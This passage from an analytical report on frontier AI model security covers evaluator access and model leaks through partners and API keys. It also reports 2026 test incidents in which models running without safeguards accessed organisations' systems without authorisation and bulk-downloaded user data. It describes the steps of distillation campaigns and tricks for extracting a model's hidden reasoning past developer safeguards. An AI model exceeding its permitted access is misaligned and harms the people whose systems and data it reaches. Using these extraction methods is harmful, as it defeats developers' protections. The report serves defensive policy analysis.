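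At both companies, evaluators work on equipment the developer provides. This makes it easier to keep sensitive records off the evaluators' own systems, where METR's mishap in May exposed some. But someone who steals an evaluator's login can now get into the developer's network. What they can reach there depends on the evaluator's permissions, as it would with a staff login.

### Government testing

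Governments test unreleased models too. According to Hurel and colleagues, the UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has tested models before deployment under agreements with developers, and its mandate has focused on national security since 2025. Because these agreements are voluntary, a developer can refuse access that it considers unsafe or inconvenient.

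Neither institute appears to have published security terms as detailed as METR's. Hurel and colleagues considered only evaluation companies and independent researchers, not the institutes. The UK institute tested Mythos 5 with the cyber safeguards off. An institute that tests models from several developers is also an attractive target, as is METR, because one break-in could give an attacker access to more than one company's unreleased models.

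### The incidents of July and August 2026

Two disclosures in the summer of 2026 showed how weak the controls around such tests could be. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. An error in a third party's test environment had left the models connected to the internet. On 4 August, the UK institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's own tests, for which it had deliberately given the model internet access.

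In all these tests the models ran without their cyber safeguards, as is standard for measuring what a model can do. Some of the models weren't public. Anthropic later found a fourth incident in the same partner's tests, and the four incidents involved an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 and an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5. So some of a developer's strongest models can run at outside test sites without these safeguards and beyond the developer's main defences.

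Anthropic admitted that its big security effort in the spring had overlooked evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all". Anthropic had relied largely on each test environment being configured correctly, and usually reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards.

One of the models downloaded a real company's user data in bulk. Anthropic reported no theft of the models, and an outgoing internet connection doesn't by itself let an attacker in. The incidents are relevant to model theft mainly as evidence about detection. The fourth incident happened in January, but Anthropic found it only in August, after missing it in a first search of about 141,000 records. A later search of 481 million records found no further case of similar severity. If neither the developer nor its partner noticed for seven months that a model was attacking real systems, they might also have missed an intruder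 quietly copying the model's answers.

Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, then resumed them under new rules. It has asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow the rules. Under these rules, the test environment should normally have no internet access, and its only outside connection should be to the model's API. Evaluators should check this before every evaluation and keep the API keys outside the environment. They should also monitor each run as it happens and stop it if the model goes beyond the agreed limits.

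These rules, especially the one about keys, should reduce the risk of theft as well as misbehaviour. But they apply to the test environment, and a thief can steal a key elsewhere. They would not have prevented the theft from METR in March, which began on a researcher's personal machine.

### Do security concerns justify the limits on evaluators?

Developers restrict evaluators' access partly for security, which can leave evaluators without the information they need. Critics suspect that security is sometimes an excuse. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that evaluators would get "employee-like access". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the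 company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Evaluators have good reasons to want more access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants evaluators to have the same access as employees. The obvious security argument for embedding them is that an evaluator who works in the developer's offices needs no new copy of the weights.

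That argument is right about weights, as long as the developer controls the equipment and blocks large transfers. Six extra accounts also add very little to the risk of a break-in. Suppose again that 1,000 employees can use the model and each account has a 0.1% chance of being compromised before release. Adding six evaluators raises the chance of at least one break-in from 63.2% to 63.5%.

An evaluator who can see training runs and source code learns methods that rivals would pay for. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so its staff could carry knowledge from one company to the other without copying a file. METR can reduce this risk by keeping its teams separate, and developers can require a break before an evaluator works for a competitor.

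The security case for restrictions is therefore strong for some kinds of access and weak for others. Withholding the weights is easy to justify, because a theft would be irreversible and evaluators can do most of their work on site. Screening evaluators and giving them company devices also makes sense and burdens them little. Restricting versions without safeguards to well-isolated environments is reasonable after the events of the summer. Refusing to show evaluators a model's reasoning is harder to justify, because four of the largest developers were able to share their models' reasoning with METR.

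Limits on evaluators' conversations with employees are harder to justify. A list of approved employees does nothing to protect the weights. It may keep some know-how from evaluators, but it also lets the company see which employees have been talking to them, which could discourage employees from sharing bad news. Limits on Slack access are easier to justify, since an attacker who took over an evaluator's account could search years of messages about unrelated projects, but Anthropic was still willing to give METR about as much access as its own risk team has. Security was probably not the only consideration, since two companies with similar secrets offered different terms.

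Restrictions on publication limit what the public and competitors can read, but they don't stop a thief who has broken into an evaluator's account. Transluce is not allowed to publish any results about OpenAI's internal-only models, so the public will learn least from Transluce about models that may never be released. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will still receive Transluce's full findings.

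METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) leaves out most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic removed it on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that it had relied on evidence it could not show. Anthropic's reason is plausible, since training know-how can be as valuable as weights. But much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it, so other experts might have been able to help. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on judgements whose basis nobody else can see.

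A delay can sometimes replace a permanent redaction. OpenAI wants assessors to give it time to fix problems before they publish, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay works well for a hole in a monitoring system, which is of little use to an attacker once the developer has closed it, but less well for a training method, which rivals could still use months later.

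## How have unreleased models leaked through partners, contractors and early users?

The best-documented leaks of unreleased or restricted models began with an authorized user or that user's login. In 2023 and 2024, two sets of weights ended up online after their developers had sent copies to outsiders. In most of the more recent leaks, people used models not intended for them, but the weights did not leak.

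### LLaMA, March 2023

On 24 February 2023, Meta offered LLaMA, a family of four language models, to researchers at institutions, government agencies and non-governmental organisations. Applicants had to agree to a noncommercial licence, and Meta decided each case separately, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. Those it approved received the model weights, so they could study and retrain the models on their own computers.

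A week later, a user of the forum 4chan posted a link to the whole set. The largest of the four models had 65 billion parameters, which at 2 bytes each take up about 130 gigabytes and fit on an ordinary external drive. LLaMA was strong for its time, beating GPT-3 on all 20 tasks tested and Google's much larger PaLM on all but two.

This leak happened in public, so Meta didn't need to detect it. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reported that somebody asked Meta to add the download link to its code page. Meta acknowledged that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" but defended its decision to share the models with researchers.

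Meta could do little to reverse the leak. It sent takedown requests, and at least one copy on the code-sharing site GitHub went offline, according to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. But the link on 4chan used BitTorrent, a system in which people who download a file also pass it on to others, so Meta had no central copy to remove.

In June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley criticised Meta in a letter (U.S. Senate, 2023) to its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They thought the company should have known that the models would spread. They asked how many researchers it had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had considered giving them access through an API instead. The main weakness was sending out complete weights, because a developer that does so has to trust every recipient's honesty and security, and a single failure is enough to leak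 the model.

Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told CyberScoop that Meta had ended up in "the worst place of all". Ordinary people still had little access to the model, but any malicious actor who looked for it could get it. Meta itself probably lost little, however, because in July 2023 it published the weights of the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

### Miqu, January 2024

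Mistral, a French AI company, gave a few customers early access to a model it had built by retraining Llama 2. Around 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted the weights on Hugging Face under the name miqu-1-70b. An anonymous 4chan user, possibly the same person, posted a link to them the same day, according to VentureBeat.

The files were a compressed copy of the model. At 4 bits each, its 70 billion parameters would take up only 35 gigabytes. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that, even compressed, the model matched or beat Mistral's best open-weight model in most early tests, and that on one benchmark only GPT-4 did better. Somebody soon converted the files back to an uncompressed format, which is more convenient for further training.

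The leak was public from the start, but the model's origin was not publicly known at first. The model used Mistral's prompt format, and one researcher wondered whether "Miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized" (quantisation is the technical term for this kind of compression). Some people suspected Mistral of leaking the model deliberately. Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that "an over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it.

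Mensch made no visible attempt to reverse the leak. He commented on the Hugging Face page that the poster "might consider attribution", and the files stayed up. He described the model as old and said that Mistral had distributed it "quite openly". The leaked copy carried a watermark, a hidden pattern that can show where a copy came from. Although a watermark can't recover leaked files, this one may have helped Mistral trace the leak to a customer, and it might discourage other customers' employees from leaking models.

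### Why developers stopped sending out weights

LLaMA and Miqu are probably the one or two irreversible leaks that RAND counted in 2024. Some developers had already stopped taking the risk of giving weights to early users. In October 2023, OpenAI said that it shared the weights of its unreleased models only with Microsoft, its technology partner, and that other outsiders used its most capable models through an API. In the VentureBeat article that quoted this statement, Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer, estimated that he spent almost half his time protecting the file that held Claude's weights.

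An outside user who has only API access can post the model's answers online, but not the model itself. That probably explains much of the change since 2024. Today, an employee like the one who leaked Miqu could leak at most a login, unless their company had the model installed on its own machines.

Weights can leak even when a developer plans to publish them. In July 2024, a copy of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model reportedly circulated online about a day before Meta released it. A leak like that does little harm if everyone can download the same file the next day. It would do more harm if the developer was delaying the release to protect people. For example, Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks, and a leak at the start of that period would have defeated the purpose of the delay.

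### The xAI keys, 2025

An API key is a string of characters that a program sends with its requests to prove that it may use a model. In early 2025, a member of the technical staff at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, accidentally included his key in code that he published on GitHub. Anyone who found the key then had the same access to the models as he did.

KrebsOnSecurity (2025), a security news site, reported that the key worked for at least 60 private or specially trained models. These models included what seemed to be an unreleased version of xAI's Grok, a research version, and models trained on data from SpaceX and Tesla, two of Elon Musk's other companies. The models' weights did not leak.

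GitGuardian, a company that scans public code for exposed keys, found the key on 2 March and automatically emailed the employee. It was sending hundreds of similar emails to other developers and did not follow up. About two months later, the security researcher Philippe Caturegli found the key independently and wrote about it on LinkedIn. GitGuardian checked, found that the key still worked, and wrote to xAI directly on 30 April.

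By then, the key had been public for at least 59 days. xAI replied after 12 hours and asked GitGuardian to resubmit the report through a bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for reporting flaws. A few hours later, xAI revoked the key and the code disappeared from GitHub. GitGuardian pointed out that someone asking the right questions might have got the private models to reveal intellectual property from their training data, though there is no public evidence that anyone did.

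In July, someone outside xAI made a similar mistake. Marko Elez, who worked for the US government's Department of Government Efficiency, accidentally published a key to more than four dozen xAI models, according to a second KrebsOnSecurity (2025) report. Revoking the key that an employee had exposed earlier did not prevent an outside user from making the same mistake.

### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

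When Anthropic began its restricted release of Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it gave access to 11 named partners and around 40 other organisations. David Lindner, a security executive interviewed in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), said that thousands of people at these companies could probably use the model. Anthropic also had contractors who used its models for evaluation and training.

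A handful of people in a private online forum started using Mythos Preview that same day, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported two weeks later. The group collected information about unreleased AI models in a channel on Discord, a chat service. One member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). The group used that person's login and worked out the model's location from what members knew of Anthropic's usual practices. Some of that knowledge came from a data breach at Mercor, a startup that recruits people to train AI models.

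The group used the model, and Bloomberg's source said the group could also access other unreleased Anthropic models. It reportedly avoided cyberattacks to escape notice. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* gives building simple websites as an example of what the group did instead. In a September threat report, Anthropic (2026) said it had found no malicious activity on Mythos or Fable models in the cyber operations it described, which ran from December 2025 to August 2026. This is consistent with the group's account, but it covers only what Anthropic detected.

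Bloomberg learned of the access from a person familiar with the matter, and the group proved it with screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said it was "investigating a report", which suggests its own monitoring had not flagged the access. By then the group had had access for two weeks, and according to Quiroz-Gutierrez it still did when Bloomberg published.

Anthropic could cut off the login but could not take back the outputs the group already had, though that hardly matters if they were mostly simple websites. It said it had no evidence that its own systems were affected or that the activity went beyond the vendor's environment.

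The login belonged to a contractor, not a partner, so Anthropic could have halved the number of partners without stopping the group. Lindner thought a leak was bound to happen because each organisation that Anthropic added made one more likely, which is true in general but doesn't describe this case well. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) places the weakness in the gap between Anthropic's controls on its own systems and the controls of a vendor with access.

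Information leaks also helped the group. The Mercor breach exposed none of Anthropic's models, but it gave the group some of the information it needed to find one. Fortune had already reported that Mythos existed, after a security lapse left details of the model in a publicly accessible database. Disclosure of facts about a model is the least serious kind of loss, but it can make unauthorised use easier, so developers have some reason to keep even dull details private, such as their naming conventions.

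### Was the contractor key a separate event?

Anthropic's August risk report describes unauthorised use of Mythos Preview that sounds much like what Bloomberg reported. According to The Next Web, a few contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to get an API key, then used models outside their assigned work. Anthropic received an outside tip in April.

| | Bloomberg's story, as reported in April | Anthropic's account in August |
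|---|---|---|
| Who got in | A handful of forum members, one of them employed by a contractor | A few contractors at data-labelling vendors |
| How | The contractor's login, and a guess at where the model was | A flaw that let them obtain an API key |
| Which models | Mythos Preview, and reportedly other unreleased models | Mythos Preview and others |
| Time with Mythos Preview | From 7 April to about 21 April | About two weeks, on a route that was open for several weeks |
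| How it came to light | A source told Bloomberg | An outside tip in April |
| Known limits | No evidence of access beyond the vendor's environment | No theft of weights, and no access to customer data or core networks |

The two accounts probably describe the same event. The month, the length of access and the involvement of a vendor all match, and in both accounts Anthropic learned of the problem from outside. The other models are also consistent with a single event, because if the route was already open before 7 April, contractors could have used it for older models and found Mythos Preview on it later.

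Most of the differences between the accounts have plausible explanations. People who label data for Anthropic also compare and test its models, so a journalist could reasonably say that their employer "evaluates" the models. A login and an API key are different, but someone with one may be able to get the other. Bloomberg's report that the group still had access is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that it contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it. Perhaps Anthropic first heard about it from Bloomberg's request for comment, shortly after the source had told Bloomberg that the group still had access.

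None of this proves that the events were the same, and The Next Web's August article doesn't connect them. If they were separate, outsiders or contractors reached Anthropic's most restricted model through vendors twice in about a month.

According to the August account, the version of Mythos Preview that the contractors used had no filters to block help with biological weapons. Mowshowitz says Anthropic reviewed the logs and considers the risk low. He agrees that nobody is likely to have used the model for such weapons and worries far more about distillation. A few people typing questions by hand could not collect enough answers to imitate a model, but a program with a key could collect a great many in two weeks.

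Once Anthropic knew, it contained the leak in 90 minutes, less than 1% of the two weeks that the contractors had the model. An even faster response would have prevented almost none of the exposure, whereas monitoring that detected them on the second day would have prevented more than 85% of it.

### Why logins and keys reached so much

Many of these logins and keys gave access to far more than their owners' work required. An xAI employee may have needed several models, but probably not all 60 that the key opened, some of which were trained on another company's data. The contractors' key opened models unrelated to their tasks. If each key had worked for only one or two models, the same mistakes would have exposed much less, and perhaps nothing unreleased.

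Anthropic also seems to have relied partly on outsiders not knowing where to find Mythos Preview. That can delay strangers, but it does little to stop contractors who have seen how the company organises its other models. Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio, told SiliconANGLE that the group had needed only "a contractor, a URL pattern and a Day-One guess" rather than a sophisticated attack.

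Outside vendors give model access to people the developer has never met. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people could use Claude models through Anthropic's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. Vendors vetted these people, but many vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers Anthropic worries about. Anthropic admitted that such an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors before April 2026. The forum group needed only one person who would knowingly break the rules to get at a better model, and if just one in 10,000 of the people with access would do so, there would be five.

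Few of the 50,000 would have had any way to reach an unreleased model, and most had no reason to try. But a developer can't vet that many people as carefully as its own staff, so it has to limit what each account can do.

Warnings also went to people who could not or did not act on them. GitGuardian first emailed the employee who had made the mistake, not xAI's security team, and later spent hours looking for the right address. Publishing a security contact where people can easily find it takes little effort and might have shortened that exposure from two months to a few days.

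### What the known cases have in common

| Case | Who had legitimate access | What got out | How it came to light | How long it lasted | What could be undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 2023 | Researchers whom Meta approved | Weights of four models | A public post on 4chan | Permanent | Almost nothing; Meta had some copies taken down |
| Miqu, 2024 | Mistral's early customers | Compressed weights | Public posts on Hugging Face and 4chan | Permanent | Nothing; Mistral left the files up |
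| First xAI key, 2025 | An xAI employee | Access to at least 60 models | GitGuardian and an independent researcher | At least 59 days | xAI revoked the key |
| Mythos Preview, 2026 (Bloomberg) | A contractor's employee | Access to Mythos Preview, and reportedly other models | A source told Bloomberg | At least two weeks | Anthropic could end the access, but not recover the answers |
| Contractor key, 2026 (Anthropic; probably the same event) | Contractors at data-labelling vendors, for other work | Access to Mythos Preview and other models | An outside tip | About two weeks for Mythos Preview | Anthropic contained it within 90 minutes |

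In both well-documented weight leaks, Meta's and Mistral's, the developer had given the files to outsiders, so nobody had to break in. The later cases came from keys, shared logins and vendors, and the developer could end each one once it knew. Keeping the weights in-house and offering an API has therefore made the typical known leak much less serious, even as the models have become more dangerous.

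Two of the table's five rows involve vendors, but those rows probably describe one event, and the first xAI key came from the company's own employee. The table shows that vendors are a weakness, but four or five cases are too few to show that they are a worse one than staff. The cases also don't show how often restricted access works as intended, because a contractor who keeps a login private doesn't make the news.

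These leaks are also a biased sample because of how they came to light. Two were public posts, outsiders reported the rest, and no developer is known to have discovered its leak through its own monitoring. Companies may catch many intruders early and say nothing, in which case their monitoring is better than this table suggests. They may also miss intruders who never boast about their access. After discovering that its filters had been off on the feedback platforms for 11 months, Anthropic concluded that it was more likely to have other, similar problems it didn't know about.

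### Why a theft by a state could go unrecorded

No public account attributes any of these leaks to a state. Linwei Ding's conviction for economic espionage is the nearest case, but he took know-how from Google, not a model.

That is weak evidence that states have stolen no models, because an intelligence agency with a copy of an unreleased model would tell nobody, unlike the people in the table. Whoever leaked LLaMA and Miqu wanted others to have them, and the forum group gave a journalist a demonstration.

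A theft by a state becomes publicly known only if the developer notices it, someone traces it to that state, and someone discloses the finding. Suppose, for illustration, that each step has a 50% chance of happening if the previous one did. One theft in eight would then become known. If there had been three thefts, the chance that none became known would be (7/8)³, or about 67%.

The same reasoning shows how little the lack of reports should change anyone's mind. Take a person who thought beforehand that there was a 30% chance that a state had stolen one frontier model, and a 70% chance that none had:

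| Chance that such a theft would become public | The person's estimate after hearing of none |
|---|---|
| 12.5% | 27% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 90% | 4% |

The lack of reports is reassuring only if nearly all thefts become public, which is doubtful. Anthropic took seven months to find that one of its models had attacked a real system during a test, even though it had records of the test. According to Mowshowitz, its August risk report treated nation-state attacks as outside the scope of its weight protection, which he thought was not good enough. A government that learned of a theft might also keep it secret to protect its sources.

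A state trying to steal a frontier model wouldn't need to invent a new kind of operation. In 2023, RAND's researchers said there was evidence that attackers actively used the attack methods on the researchers' list, in some cases widely, according to VentureBeat. That evidence concerns attacks in general and doesn't show that anyone has used these methods to steal a frontier model.

Lindner went further, telling Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random forum could get access to Mythos, then "it's already been breached by China". He offered no evidence. The forum group's success suggests that a state could also have used the model through a vendor, by finding or recruiting a contractor. But the group never came close to accessing the weights, so its success is poor evidence that China or anyone else has a copy.

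The abilities of Chinese models are weak evidence against Lindner's guess. If Chinese developers routinely had the latest American weights, their best models would probably trail American ones by less than the several months that most estimates find. However, an intelligence agency might keep a stolen model for its own hacking without sharing it with developers, and outsiders could not detect that by comparing test scores.

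## Does weight security still matter once a model is available by API?

Weight security still matters after release because a paying customer gets only the answers the developer chooses to provide, and only for as long as the developer provides them. Someone who has the weights can ignore both limits. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the clearest example.

### One set of weights, two products

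In its system card, Anthropic describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as two configurations of one model, with "the same underlying model weights". The main difference is Fable 5's classifiers, separate programs that screen requests for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts at distillation, and work on building frontier language models.

When a classifier flags a request in one of Anthropic's apps, the older and weaker Opus 4.8 answers it, and the app tells the user. API customers get this fallback only if they set it up. The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Splits Its Most Powerful Model Into Public and Restricted Tiers* quotes an example from Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, in which a student asks for help finding flaws in a software package, Fable 5 refuses, and Opus 4.8 responds.

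In tests on cyber tasks, Fable 5 does about as well as Opus 4.8, while Mythos 5 scores far higher. Anthropic also thinks that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers with chemical or biological weapons. A thief who copied the weights from a machine that serves Fable 5 would have Mythos 5, the restricted model, and Anthropic could not vet the thief first or cut off access afterwards.

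Good filters make the weights more attractive to steal. If anyone could get Fable 5 to write cyberattacks through the API, a criminal would have little reason to steal terabytes of well-guarded files. According to The Deep Dive, Anthropic said that the hackers it had invited to attack Fable 5's defences found no way past them. The system card describes breaking the cyber safeguards as extremely difficult, though not impossible.

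### What the weights add

| | Paying user of Fable 5 | Someone with the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Classifiers block some subjects or pass them to a weaker model | No classifiers, and refusals that more training can remove |
| Monitoring | Anthropic can examine requests and answers | Nobody else sees them |
| Bans | Anthropic can close the account or demand proof of identity | Nobody can impose one |
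| Usage limits | $10 per million tokens sent and $50 per million received, within the provider's limits | Only the holder's own computing power |
| Retraining | Only what the provider offers | Any training the holder can manage |
| Study of internals | Answers and summarised reasoning | The full reasoning and every number inside the model |
| Secrecy | The provider can learn who is using the model and for what | Complete, unless someone notices the theft |
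| After withdrawal | Access ends | Use continues |

Retraining is an important difference between having API access to a model and holding its weights. Some developers let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples, but the developer decides which models to offer and runs the training. Anthropic said in its February risk report that Haiku 4.5 was the most capable model it or its customers had fine-tuned in this way. Haiku 4.5 is much weaker than Opus 4.6, the best model at the time. Someone who held the weights of Opus 4.6 could have trained it on any data they had.

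A customer also learns little about how the model works. *Behold Mythos!*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the parameter count, architecture, and training data and methods as undisclosed by Anthropic. The weights would directly reveal the parameter count and give strong hints about the architecture, but they would reveal much less about the training data.

Weight security still matters once a model is available by API, because an intelligence agency with its own copy of the weights could use the model without the provider seeing its requests. API users have less secrecy than they may realise. rud.is reports that Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, because a cyberattack or weapons project can consist of many requests that each look harmless. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*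 (2026), describes a user, believed by Anthropic to be affiliated with the Chinese military, who uploaded surveillance footage of a single person and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. The user thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi, but Moonshot had passed the request to Claude without telling them.

The withdrawal of Fable 5 under the US order of June 2026 cut off its customers for 19 days, but it would not have stopped anyone with a stolen copy from using the model.

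API customers do have some advantages over a thief. They don't need their own computers or engineers to run the model, and they can switch to the next version the day it comes out, while a stolen copy falls further behind with each release.

### How distillation works

A rival that can't steal the weights can try to copy some of the model's abilities through the API. In distillation, the model being copied is the "teacher" and the model that learns from it is the "student". The steps are:

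1. The rival chooses the skills it wants and collects prompts that call for them, such as thousands of programming tasks.
2. It sends the prompts to the teacher, usually from many accounts, and saves the answers. It tries to get the teacher's reasoning too.
3. It discards poor answers and tidies up the rest, often with the help of another model.
4. It trains the student on the saved text. At each point in an answer, the student assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts its weights to make the teacher's actual token more likely.

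If the teacher answers a prompt *x* with tokens *y₁* to *yₙ*, training reduces the sum of −log *p*(*yᵢ* | *x*, *y₁* … *yᵢ₋₁*), where *p* is the probability the student gives each token. A token that the student gave a probability of 10% adds 2.3 to the sum, while one it gave 50% adds 0.7. After enough examples, the student also tends to answer new prompts much as the teacher would.

The rival can then use reinforcement learning, with the teacher writing practice tasks or grading the student's attempts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, using Claude as a grader.

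Distillation is also a legitimate technique that companies use to make smaller, cheaper models from their own large ones. A company with the weights, or a thief who stole them, has an advantage over someone using only the API, because the weights let them read the large model's probability for every possible token, whereas an ordinary API answer gives only the selected token.

Reasoning ability transfers particularly well. Anthropic found in its own experiments that a student can become more capable in dangerous areas such as biology and hacking even if the saved exchanges contain little about those subjects. The student gets none of the classifiers that safeguard the teacher, and it learns to refuse only if its training data includes refusals, which a rival can leave out. The student also doesn't receive the teacher's weights or architecture, so the rival must start with a reasonably good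 model of its own.

This is why developers try to hide the reasoning. Claude returns a thinking signature, a reference to its raw reasoning that Anthropic's systems can look up when the conversation continues. Moonshot and DeepSeek got around this by saving the signature, opening a new session and getting Claude to turn the signature back into the full text. Another company tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different trick for extracting the reasoning. Most failed, but it used the few that worked in a larger campaign.

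### The campaigns that Anthropic disclosed

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted more than 13 million exchanges (a request and its answer) from MiniMax, 3.4 million from Moonshot and 150,000 from DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used proxy services that resell it. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with unrelated traffic.

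The September report named seven Chinese companies and described much larger campaigns. Anthropic gave totals for five of them:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges, at least | Average per day | Main method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million | Made Claude write its reasoning into its answers |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 | Sent customers' requests to Claude and saved some of the exchanges |
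| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 | Sent some users' requests to Claude and extracted its reasoning |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 | Recorded Claude's reasoning, then had Claude clean it up |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 | Replayed its own users' sessions through Claude |

Alibaba's total is about nine times the combined figure from February. Anthropic says the company used the material in versions 3.5 to 3.7 of its Qwen models. At its peak, the campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is roughly 850 per account, or one every 100 seconds, which a legitimate customer's coding agent could easily match. Checking accounts one at a time would therefore reveal little, so Anthropic looks for patterns across many accounts.

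The other two companies, SenseTime and MiniMax, are harder to measure. SenseTime bought saved conversations from data vendors. MiniMax used a shell company to set up a reseller of American models, and Anthropic thinks it did this to collect the conversations.

All these figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses and campaigns for tighter limits on selling chips to China. Outsiders can't check its logs, but its evidence sounds reasonably specific. In February it traced DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers and matched Moonshot's accounts to the public profiles of senior employees. Other companies had also seen some of the same activity on their own platforms.

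The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much ability the companies gained. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean data it had already collected, and some of Moonshot's served its customers. Anthropic also found that far fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected can improve a student model significantly. According to rud.is, Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if the attacker gets about 10,000 transcripts and a real improvement on high-risk tests. At Fable 5's price, 10,000 answers of 20,000 tokens each would cost $10,000 plus the cost of the input, which would not deter a determined developer.

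### Does copying through the API make theft redundant?

Stealing a model's weights may seem a waste of effort if a rival can get the model's abilities so easily through distillation. A break-in could take a team of specialists months and cause a diplomatic crisis, while distillation takes some fake accounts and a credit card. If those accounts are banned, the rival loses nothing else. In a July 2026 statement published by Anthropic, Amodei wrote that distillation can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier. If he is right, a Chinese developer could reasonably decide that theft isn't worth the trouble.

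But distillation is slower than theft. The rival has to collect the answers, train a student and test it, while a thief with suitable computers can use the model at once. A rival also can't start distilling a model until it has some access to it. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the public can't use. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. It was evidently watching for the release, and with stolen weights it could have started earlier.

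Distillation also copies only part of the model. Helen Toner, interim head of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former OpenAI board member, told US senators in April that distillation can't be used to steal a model "wholesale" (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). She said it can speed up or replace some stages of building a model, mainly by providing training data. A thief with the weights, however, gets the finished model, which is one reason she called weights the highest-priority secret for AI companies to protect.

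It is less clear whether developers can detect and block distillation. Anthropic caught MiniMax's first campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and no developer could expect to see a competent theft of model weights so clearly. But Alibaba's campaign reached 151 million exchanges over three months, and when Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to another. A company that buys saved conversations, as SenseTime did, may never query Anthropic's models itself.

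The newest defences may work better. For Fable 5, a smaller model paraphrases much of the text that Claude writes between tool calls, because that text resembles reasoning. Anthropic tested this by training models on real transcripts. The defences clearly reduced what these models learned about coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic described the defences as "not yet highly robust" against people who try to get round them.

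Z.ai's attempt to copy hacking skills is the best test so far of how well blocking works. The company first tried Fable 5, but the safeguards spoiled so much of the material that Z.ai gave up and turned to Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, which its employees thought had weaker safeguards. Blocking therefore worked for Fable 5, but Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released soon afterwards, was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at producing working exploits. Nobody outside Z.ai knows how much of that ability came from distillation, but one developer's good defences didn't stop Z.ai from acquiring it.

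People also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers overall. Anthropic claimed in February that these developers' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. Toner thought that public information could not show how large the effect was. She considered it unlikely that distillation was the main reason Chinese companies keep up, and pointed out that their researchers are innovative. The September figures make a larger role more plausible, but they measure how hard the companies tried, not how much they gained.

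Copying through the API therefore gives rival developers less need to steal weights, but theft is still useful to them. API copying changes very little for most criminals, since they can't train a frontier model from transcripts. Defences against distillation may even make theft more tempting. According to rud.is, Anthropic expects the weights to become more attractive by comparison each time a company checks its customers more strictly or hides more of the reasoning. Toner warned against concentrating on distillation so much that other threats get less attention.

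### How much of the value does an API already provide?

In the earlier worked example, this share differed from one thief to another. Nobody has measured it, but the evidence supports rough guesses:

| Who wants the model | What Fable 5's API leaves out | Likely share available through the API |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary business | Some harmless requests that the filters catch by mistake | 90% or more |
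| A rival developer | Full reasoning, help with building frontier models, and the internals | Perhaps half |
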